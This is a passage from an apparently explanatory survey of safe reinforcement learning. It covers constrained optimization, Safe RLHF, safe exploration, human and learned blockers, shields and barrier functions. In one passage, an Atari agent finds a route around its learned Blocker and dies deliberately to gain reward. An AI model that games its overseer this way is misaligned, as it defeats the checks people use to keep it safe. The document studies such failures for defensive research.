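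| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.1 | 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 81% | −2.3 | 17 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| SB-TRPO (their method) | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |

The reward in this task increases as the robot approaches its goal, so a robot that never moved would score about zero. It would also never collide with anything, because the obstacles do not move. A high rate of episodes without violations is therefore evidence of a good policy only if the agent also performs its task. CPO's agents did worse than a motionless robot would on both reward and collisions.

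Wagner and colleagues use an example to explain why CPO becomes so cautious, and it fits the cart well. Suppose the cart has not yet learned to brake reliably at the ward door, beside the stairs. With a limit of zero, any fall puts CPO into recovery, where it changes the cart's behaviour in whatever way reduces falls fastest. The cart could learn either to brake at the door or to stay away from it. While the cart still sometimes fails to brake, going to the door more often would increase the risk of a fall, so CPO never makes those trips more likely. By the time the cart has learned to brake, it has largely stopped going to the door, and nothing in the recovery step encourages it to start again.

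At each update, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimization) requires only a fixed fraction β of the cost reduction that a small step could achieve, which leaves room to improve the reward. It has no separate recovery phase. With β at 1, it behaves much like CPO. The experiments used a β of 0.75.

In practice, the algorithm calculates two steps, one that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, and mixes them. Suppose the cost step would lower the cart's cost by 4, while the reward step would raise it by 2. With β at 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 3. If μ is the share of the cost step in the mixture, then

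$$(1-\mu)\times 2+\mu\times(-4)=-3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu=\tfrac56$$

The update is five-sixths cost step and one-sixth reward step. If the reward step already lowers the cost by 3 or more, μ is zero and the agent uses only the reward step. For tasks with a finite number of states, Wagner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The proof does not cover the practical version, which estimates both steps from noisy samples.

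The direction of the updates supports their explanation. In a task where Car has to circle within boundaries, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the direction that improves reward, or pointed away from it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to that direction, so they usually made some progress on the task.

SB-TRPO clearly balanced safety and reward better than PPO-Lagrangian on the Point goal task. It had more episodes without violations, and its average reward was almost the same and varied much less between training runs. Whether it was better than CPO depends on the application. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made agents steadily safer but reduced their reward, so β only adjusts the trade-off between the two. On an easier task, in which a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, CPO and SB-TRPO both avoided violations in almost every episode and earned about the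 same reward.

None of the methods came close to zero cost on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO had a violation in 32 percent of Point goal episodes, and since its average cost across all episodes was 18, the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56 unsafe steps. The same policy would meet the customary limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare cost signals and noisy estimates limit all the methods, and they recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards during deployment.

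### Humanoids and drones

Most of these results come from simulated robots. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech trained policies in simulation and then ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The RSGF-RL method limits how much of the remaining safety margin each update can use. Suppose this share is 10 percent. If the cart's cost is 5 below the limit, the next policy may raise it by at most 0.5. If the cost is 20 above the limit, the next policy must lower it by at least 2. CPO would require the full reduction of 20 at once and ignore reward if that were impossible. RSGF-RL takes the step that meets its 10 percent condition and is closest to the one that would improve reward fastest.

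With exact information, an agent that starts within the limit would stay within it throughout training. In practice, the program estimates costs from a finite number of runs, so the agent can exceed the limit. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the violation stays below a certain bound. This bound depends on the bias in the estimates and on sampling error, which shrinks with more runs.

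They also wanted to limit the probability that an episode contains any violation. Limiting it directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. Instead, they limited the average number of unsafe steps per episode, which also limits the probability if the average is kept low enough. For example, if a robot averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, at most 5 percent of episodes can contain one. This method makes the robot more cautious than the probability limit requires, because an episode with 20 unsafe steps counts 20 times toward the average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses a different method to limit the probability and builds it into CPO's update.

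The humanoid learned to walk, to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres. On the squatting task in simulation, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and performed better. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian and performed very similarly. The drone learned to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

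Ordinary PPO with a penalty for unsafe steps did about as well as RSGF-RL at squatting when the penalty had the right weight. That weight varied a great deal between tasks, and nobody knew it in advance. In the drone task, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable. With the constrained method, the researchers did not have to search for the weight, which was its practical advantage. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some conditions of their theorems, including the required number of runs, and that they have no tight estimates of the biases. The evidence for the robots' good performance is therefore experimental, and the proofs do not guarantee it.

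### Language models

Developers can train a language model in the same way by treating a prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, a more helpful answer to someone asking how to commit a murder is also more harmful.

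*Safe RLHF* (Peking University, 2023) limits average harm and was, by its own account, the first work to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which raised their agreement from about 62 percent for a single overall judgement to 69 percent for helpfulness and 67 percent for safety. One model learned to score helpfulness, and its score served as the reward. Another learned to score harm, and its score, positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, served as the cost. Because this cost can be negative, unlike the cost in the robot tasks, the multiplier can fall even when the limit is zero.

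The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. On their own test prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier was not the only cause, because before the second and third rounds the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training. They tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. The work covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

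Later work keeps the two separate scores but changes how training enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the adjustable multiplier, λ, to models that accept images as well as text. It updates the logarithm of λ so that λ stays positive. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, which cannot oscillate, but someone has to choose its size. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps an adjustable multiplier but gives it a maximum value. This stops the multiplier from growing without end, but if the maximum is lower than the value needed to enforce the limit, the model will exceed the limit. The paper tested this method on Pythia-70m, which has about a hundredth of Alpaca-7B's parameters, so the results show little about how it would work on large models.

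*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces its response.

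## Avoiding danger while still learning

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both learn from costs that the agent has incurred. On a real machine, this conflicts with the aim of avoiding harm. As Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error*, an agent with no model and no prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only by trying it or a similar one.

### Two identical doors

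Suppose the hospital cart has to fetch medicines and comes to two doors, one leading to the storeroom and the other to an empty lift shaft. The cart has never opened either door, and its sensors detect no difference between them. Let q be the probability that it tries the left door first. The cart falls with probability q if the shaft is on the left and 1 − q if it is on the right. Because the cart has the same information in both cases, q is the same, and the two risks add up to 1. So in at least one of the two arrangements, the cart has at least a 50 percent chance of falling. With ten such pairs of doors in a row, there is some arrangement in which its chance of surviving is at most 1 in 1,024.

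A better algorithm would not help, because it would have no information to tell the doors apart. A heavier penalty for falling would not help either, because it would apply equally to both doors. The cart can stay safe by opening neither door, but then it never fetches the medicines. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Some theoretical results avoid the problem by how they define success. Plaut and colleagues point out that one common definition compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present state. By that standard, a cart at the bottom of the shaft is performing perfectly, because no action would help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows where such definitions can lead by proving that, in sufficiently difficult environments, asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed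 or incapacitated. The performance of these agents eventually becomes as good as possible, but this requires a great deal of exploration.

The same paper compares safe exploration to childhood. Parents try to create surroundings where a child can break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves, she should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to explore.

### What the agent can know in advance

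A safe learner therefore has to start with some knowledge, though it may not need much. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. That person needs very little prior knowledge to tell which is safer.

One useful form of knowledge is a policy already known to be safe, such as a slow route that avoids both doors. The cart can fall back on this policy, but can't learn from it what is behind either door. Another form is smoothness, an assumption much like local generalization. If a cart stops easily from 1 metre per second, it can probably stop from 1.1. Wachi and colleagues note that without such regularity in the costs, an agent cannot infer whether an untried action is safe.

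Demonstrations can teach the cart which door the porters use. However, Saunders and colleagues warn that any difference between the person's behaviour and the learned copy can be unsafe, and that further reinforcement learning can introduce new catastrophic behaviour. A person can also watch the cart and stop it at the wrong door.

The most powerful form of knowledge is a model of how the relevant objects move. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* combines such a model with camera images. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train an object detector to locate whatever matters for safety. They need only one picture of each object and one background, which they combine into many artificial scenes. A theorem-proving program then produces a monitor that classifies each action as safe or unsafe, allowing for errors in the detected positions. When the agent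 proposes an unsafe action, the system replaces it with a random safe one. The policy learns from the whole image, so nobody has to label the objects that affect only reward.

In four simulated environments, ordinary PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, while the verified agent took none. The verified agent gave up little or no reward by acting safely, and in a car-following task it earned 967 points to PPO's 529. One environment gave the agent an incentive to break the rules, because hitting an obstacle produced more rubbish that it could collect for reward. The guarantee also assumes that at least one safe action remains after any series of safe actions, which is not true for a cart already sliding on wax.

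### Growing a safe region

If designers lack a reliable model, the agent can learn one cautiously from a safe starting point. Many methods do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar. The error bars are narrow near past observations and widen further away. How quickly they widen depends on the kernel, a function that specifies how closely the outputs for two inputs x and x′ should be related. A common choice is

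$$k(x,x')=\alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where α sets the overall size of the variation and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far one observation is informative about others. The agent takes an action only if even the pessimistic end of the error bar is acceptable:

$$\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\le b$$

Here μ is the predicted cost, σ the standard deviation of the prediction, β the degree of caution and b the limit.

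Suppose the cart always starts braking 3 metres from the stairs and has to learn how fast it can safely approach. It has tried speeds up to 2 metres per second. For 2.4 metres per second, the model predicts a stopping distance of 1.4 metres, give or take 0.6. The pessimistic figure is 2 metres, so the cart may try that speed. For 3 metres per second, the prediction is 2.3 metres, give or take 1.5. The pessimistic figure is 3.8 metres, so the cart may not try that speed yet. Once the cart has stopped successfully from 2.4 metres per second, the error bar at 3 metres per second might shrink to 0.5. The pessimistic figure would then be 2.8 metres, and the cart could try the higher speed.

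A safe next step can still lead to an irrecoverable state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore combines the Gaussian process with a simple backup controller. The designers must supply this controller in advance, along with a set of states in which it can keep the system indefinitely. For the cart, these might be states in which it is moving slowly and far from the stairs.

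Before each step, the program predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and the backup controller then took over for N steps. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids, regions that should contain the true state at each step with very high probability. If every ellipsoid stays clear of danger and the last one lies inside the backup controller's set, the agent may act. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The agent can therefore go well outside the backup controller's set as long as it can get back. The agent also practises in simulations using the learned model, where a crash does no damage.

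An episode's total risk is guaranteed to be no more than the sum of the risks of its steps. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, a 1,000-step episode has a total risk of at most 10 percent. Checking such a small risk by random sampling would take about 46,000 simulated runs for every action, so Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the ellipsoids directly. The table shows results for four of their ten tasks at the end of training, averaged over five runs. "Safe" is the measured probability of staying safe.

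| Task | Gaussian process with backup | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole at a target speed | return 30.7, safe 1.000 | return 152.0, safe 0.980 | return 171.0, safe 0.811 |
| Driving up a hill | return 91.3, safe 1.000 | return −30.4, safe 0.995 | return 73.2, safe 0.884 |
| Steering around an obstacle | return 22.9, safe 1.000 | return 15.3, safe 0.939 | return 34.2, safe 0.000 |
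| Hopping on one leg | return 1,000, safe 1.000 | return 1,005, safe 0.976 | return 624, safe 0.000 |

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian start without a backup controller. The perfect safety scores describe only the end of training. Training begins with random experience, and some violations occurred before the Gaussian process had learned to give accurate error bars. If each violation destroyed a cart, the hospital would lose some carts in that period. On the hopping task, the backup controller took over at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing, and the return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region it can hold.

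The error bars are reliable only if the smoothness assumption holds. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a ground robot explored unpredictable terrain with far fewer violations than with earlier methods, and the remaining ones came mainly from poorly chosen Gaussian process settings. This could happen at a stairwell, for example. The corridor floor is level up to the top step, so a model of floor height with a long length scale would predict with high confidence that the floor stays level beyond it. The designers would do better to model something that changes gradually, such as stopping distance.

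Industrial processes often suit the method better. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) explores the settings of connected water tanks whose levels must stay between 45 and 87 percent. One level briefly dropped to 44.8 percent without the safety layer, but there were no violations in about 2,000 seconds with it. Larger problems are harder because the computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations. Approximations reduce this, but Goodall and Belardinelli expect the method to struggle above about 20 state dimensions.

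### Letting a person block bad actions

Saunders and colleagues used a person's judgement instead of a mathematical safety condition. A person watches the agent at every step, blocks any catastrophic action before it takes effect, and substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty for the attempt. The program records which actions the person blocked and trains a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. The Blocker then permanently takes over from the person.

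They tested this on three Atari games. The catastrophes to avoid were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers blocked dangerous actions themselves for 4.5 hours per game, with the games slowed down. An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

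An agent that explores for reward also searches, in effect, for its overseer's mistakes, as happened with an earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the easy first level and earn more points. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen and waited in the corner for the Coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

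The larger obstacle is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Training a Blocker on an agent that was already this careful would take about 110 days. The safer the agent, the longer a person has to wait for examples of what to block.

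The experiments also included only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, unlike the fall of a cart that is already sliding on wax.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several later systems that use human interventions more efficiently. RLIF treats the moment when a person steps in as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal. HIL-SERL stores the corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. These systems still generally need an operator to watch and decide when to act. *UniIntervene++* gives that job to a second agent, which learns alongside the first, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

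*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the person but requires a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. The learner proposes an action, and if the rule forbids it, the guardian substitutes the nearest permitted one. When the learner estimates the value of a future state, it counts only permitted actions, so it doesn't plan around moves that the guardian would block. In the Atari game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for a learned classifier, the best of the alternatives. In a separate comparison, the system also scored higher than an unguarded agent in all five games. The method avoids the months of labelling, but somebody has to write the rule, which is much easier for an Atari game than for a hospital corridor.

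### Remembering what came before a disaster

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. As an agent learns to avoid catastrophes, they disappear from its recent experience, and the network gradually stops predicting that they are bad. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action in a risky position varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

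Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) address this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. After every catastrophe, their program stores the last few states before it in a permanent "danger" memory. The number of states is the fear radius. Earlier states, and those from uneventful periods, go into a "safe" memory. A second network, the fear model F, trains on equal numbers of examples from both memories and estimates the probability that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. The program then lowers the value that the agent learns for a step:

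$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

Here y is the training target, Q is the estimated value of an action in the next state s′, and λ sets the strength of the fear. Half the fear model's examples always come from the danger memory, so the model keeps training on old accidents no matter how rare accidents become.

In a simple test, an agent on a hill earns more reward the higher it climbs, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent soon learned to stop in time, then forgot and repeatedly walked over the edge. With a fear radius of 5 and λ at 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. Intrinsic fear also improved reward on three Atari games. It reduced catastrophes in Asteroids but hardly changed the catastrophe rate in Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted more deaths in exchange for a higher score.

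The fear radius has to reach back to states from which the agent can still recover. In a pole-balancing task, a radius of 5 sometimes failed because the pole was already certain to fall five steps before it fell, so the researchers used 20. A radius of 5 would also be too short for the hospital cart. At 2 metres per second and ten steps a second, five steps cover the last metre before the stairs, but the cart needs 4 metres to stop on wax, so it would learn to fear only states in which it was too late to brake.

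Fear may also make an agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, a perfectly accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

Intrinsic fear prevents repeated catastrophes but not the first one, because the danger memory starts empty. Fourteen falls do no harm on a simulated hill but would be serious in a hospital. Designers could fill the memory with less harm by treating near misses as catastrophes, for instance by recording one whenever the cart crosses a line painted a few metres from the stairs.

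Wachi and colleagues also penalize the step that led to trouble, but they do so when their agent makes its emergency stop, before any harm occurs. The penalty is a constant divided by the uncertainty about how unsafe an action is, using the action for which that uncertainty is smallest. With a constant of 1, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2 points, and an uncertainty of 0.01 gives 100. Stops early in training, which may be false alarms, therefore bring small penalties, and the program revises old penalties as its estimates improve. In Safety Gym, the agents violated no constraint even during training, though this depends on the emergency stop always working.

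### Does simulation make the problem disappear?

Exploration doesn't need to be safe if the agent learns in an accurate simulator and stops learning before deployment. The agent can fall down simulated stairs as often as necessary. It can also open both doors, and if the simulated building matches the real one, the finished policy will use the right one. Even a rough simulator may be enough if the policy leaves a wide safety margin.

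Training an agent to maximise reward, however, tends to use up the safety margin. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second and the real ones by 1.6. From 3 metres per second, the simulated cart stops in 2.25 metres, so an agent rewarded for speed might learn to start braking 2.4 metres from the stairs. The real cart needs 2.8 metres, so it goes over the top step at more than 1 metre per second. People are harder to simulate than brakes, and Saunders and colleagues argue that simulating them accurately is infeasible for many tasks. They also argue that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

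Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, treat the simulator as a source of caution. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a policy that stays within its cost budget for every version of the world that the designers consider plausible. If the cart's real brakes could slow it by anything from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second every second, this cautious policy allows 3 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. The agent then explores on the real machine as long as

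$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far, d is the budget and Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the budget is 25 and the agent has used 12, it may take an action for which the second term is 10. If the term is 15, the cautious policy takes over.

The agent plans its exploration in a model that it learns from real data. Each imagined run ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the agent is credited with a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. The agent therefore does better if it finds safe behaviour that earns more than the cautious policy. In benchmark tests, SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than competing methods, and Wendl and colleagues also ran it on real hardware. They prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays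 within the budget. But the budget limits average cost, and the proof assumes the real world lies within the range the designers chose. The waxed floor is outside that range because its figure is only 0.5.

The problem also returns if the agent keeps learning after deployment, even if its simulator was perfect, because exploration brings new risks and further training can make it forget what it learned. Saunders and colleagues tested this by counting how often their trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe. It made 0.012 attempts per episode with learning on, 0.003 with learning off, and none when learning was off and it always chose its most probable action. Freezing the policy prevents forgetting, but the cart then can't adapt to a new floor. If the agent is to keep learning, something must keep checking its actions, which is why Saunders and colleagues never switch the Blocker off.

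## Shields that block dangerous actions

A shield checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The Blocker in the Atari experiments did this by imitating a person, but engineers compute most shields from a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning. Its shields depend on the model, a safety rule and the agent's observed behaviour, but not on how the agent learns, so developers can use the same shield with an agent built on a simple table or a large neural network. In its experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better.

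### Calculating the risk of an action

To build a shield, engineers first need a model of whatever matters for safety. For the hospital cart, the model includes its position, speed and chance of slipping, but not the medicines it carries or the reward it earns. Researchers call this reduced model a safety abstraction.

The engineers then write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The simplest rule for the cart is "always not fallen". *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses rules of the form "not unsafe until target", which also require the agent to reach the target.

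Some rules depend on the past. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single frame of the game does not show how many steps have passed since the pickup. Such a rule corresponds to an automaton, a simple machine whose state records how close the agent is to breaking the rule. The automaton for this rule has 31 states. If the environment is small enough to list all its states, a program can pair each of them with each state of the automaton. Breaking the rule then means reaching a forbidden pair.

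Finally, a program calculates the risk of every action by value iteration:

$$V(s)=\min_a Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

V(s) is the lowest achievable risk from state s, and Q(s, a) is the risk of taking action a and then acting as safely as possible. The program fixes V at 1 in every unsafe state and starts it at 0 everywhere else. It then applies the two equations repeatedly until the values stop changing, which spreads the risk backwards from the unsafe states.

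Suppose the cart is on a corridor tile near the stairs, where it can park, move slowly or move fast. If it moves without slipping, it can then park safely, so the lowest achievable risk is zero. If it slips, it lands on a tile beside the top step. From there, it falls with probability 0.5 if it brakes hard and 0.6 if it steers into the wall. These numbers are far too high for a real hospital, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The first round of value iteration gives the tile beside the step a risk of 0.5. The second round uses that value to calculate the risks on the corridor tile, and later rounds change nothing.

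The shield blocks every action with a risk above a threshold, here 0.01.

| Position | Action | Risk of a fall | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor tile | Park | 0 | Allow |
| Corridor tile | Move slowly | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | Allow |
| Corridor tile | Move fast | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Block |
| Beside the top step | Brake hard | 0.5 | Allow, as the least risky |
| Beside the top step | Steer into the wall | 0.6 | Block |

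Beside the top step, both actions have a risk far above the threshold. The cart must take one of them, so the shield allows only the less risky action.

The original shields had no threshold and blocked any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely, so they would never let the cart move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) extended shields to MDPs and calculated risks with probabilistic model checking, a family of methods that includes value iteration.

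Blocking an action also affects what the agent learns. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that an agent can get stuck proposing the same forbidden action if it still expects that action to earn a high reward. Their training program therefore gives blocked actions a value of zero.

An agent trained without a shield does not plan for a shield's interruptions. Once a shield is added, the agent may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or never finish its task, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025). The paper's shield intervenes earlier, when the policy could become unsafe within the next few steps. It simulates how the agent and the shield would act together, and the agent chooses the action with the best simulated result. In simple grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path. The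 agent never breaks the safety rule if engineers supply a correct safety model and a safe fallback controller.

### When small risks add up

A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. The shield allows every slow move because the cart could park immediately afterwards. But if the cart makes 100 slow moves, its chance of falling is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. Galesloot and colleagues accept this weakness and ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

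A shield could instead keep track of the risk the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot solve the problem completely. Suppose the acceptable risk is 50 percent, and a coin toss sends the cart into one of two corridors. In each corridor, it can drive safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a fall. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor, whether left or right, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always falls.

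The shield can observe which corridor the cart is in, but not what the policy would have done in the other one. If it allows both shortcuts, it permits the policy that always falls. If it blocks either shortcut, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. So no shield of this kind can enforce the limit without interfering with at least one acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues tested several compromises. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about everything it cannot observe, enforces the limit but in practice allowed the same actions as the original zero-risk shields. An optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gives a weaker guarantee. A third design commits to one set of acceptable policies and rejects the others. It enforces the limit and is much less restrictive than the pessimistic shield, but it may need a very large record of past situations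 and actions.

Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee that the total risk stays within its limit by limiting the risk of each step, as in their Gaussian process method. With a limit of 1 percent for a trip of 100 steps, each step would be allowed a risk of 0.01 percent, which would block every slow move in the example. A less cautious version subtracts only the immediate risk of each step from the risk still allowed for the trip.

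ProbShield, an earlier method, lets the agent decide in advance how to divide its risk budget among the possible next states. Before the coin toss, the agent could assign an allowance of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. This gives the shield the information it lacked in the proof, but the agent must make a much more complicated choice at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two methods on four small tasks with known probabilities, and their simpler method scored higher on all four. In a grid world with coloured bombs, for example, it scored 26.3 and ProbShield scored 19.0. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, by no more than the measurement error.

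### Two relatives from control theory

The tile example gives the cart only a few possible positions, but a real cart's position and speed vary continuously. Control engineers have developed two kinds of safety filter for such systems. Both adjust the agent's action only as much as safety requires, for example by making the cart brake slightly harder, instead of just allowing or blocking it. In their basic form, they check whether the system can stay safe rather than calculating the probability of harm.

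A control barrier function h measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the cart, h could be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. On a dry floor, the brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second, so

$$h=x-\frac{v^2}{4}$$

where x is the distance to the stairs in metres and v the speed in metres per second. At 3 metres and 2 metres per second, h is 2 metres.

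Not every measure of distance is a barrier function. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard condition:

$$\sup_{u}\;\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

In this formula, x is the whole state, f describes how the system moves without control, and B describes the effect of the control u. The left side is the highest rate of change in the margin h that any available control can achieve. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition therefore requires that some control can always keep the margin from shrinking too fast. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must not shrink at all at the edge of the safe region.

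The filter applies the control closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the inequality. If the system starts in the safe region and the model is correct, it stays there. Suppose α(h) is h per second. At 3 metres from the stairs, the cart may hold its speed of 2 metres per second but not accelerate. If it is still moving at that speed at 2 metres, the filter makes it slow by at least 1 metre per second every second. At 1 metre and the same speed, h is zero and the filter applies the brakes fully.

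*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version for systems that act in steps, in which the margin may shrink by at most a fraction s at each step. When s is 1, the filter intervenes only if the next step would leave the safe region, while a small s makes it intervene early. The paper also notes that barrier functions are generally difficult to find by hand. Even with a barrier function, the filter can fail to find a permissible action. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that this happens when safety requirements conflict with the limits of the motors or brakes. They derive checks that rule out such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with linear equations of motion.

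A predictive filter checks that the system can stay safe after an action. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that, at each step, searches for a backup plan starting with the agent's proposed action or one close to it. The plan must keep the system within its limits for N steps and end in a set of states where a simple controller can keep it safe. The system carries out only the first action, then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one.

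For the cart, the final set could be the states in which it is standing still before the top step. If each time step lasts a tenth of a second, a cart 3 metres from the stairs and moving at 2 metres per second can hold its speed for ten more time steps. It is then 1 metre from the stairs, which is exactly its stopping distance, so the only safe plan left is to brake.

As Schoellig and colleagues explain, a barrier function describes the safe region explicitly, while a predictive filter searches for a way back to the final set without calculating the safe region. The final set can be small and simple because planning extends the region in which the agent may act. However, a predictive filter needs more computation because it has to solve a planning problem over N steps, while a barrier filter has one constraint for the next moment. The planning problem can be hard to solve if the equations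 of motion are nonlinear.

### The guarantee on a wet floor

The guarantees of the shield and both filters depend on the accuracy of their models. Suppose the corridor floor is wet, the cart has no sensor for this, and it slips on a slow move with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01. The true risk of a fall is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, the same risk that made the shield block fast moves on the dry floor. But the shield still calculates 0.005 and allows the move. At 40 slow moves a day, the cart would fall about twice a day instead of once every five days.

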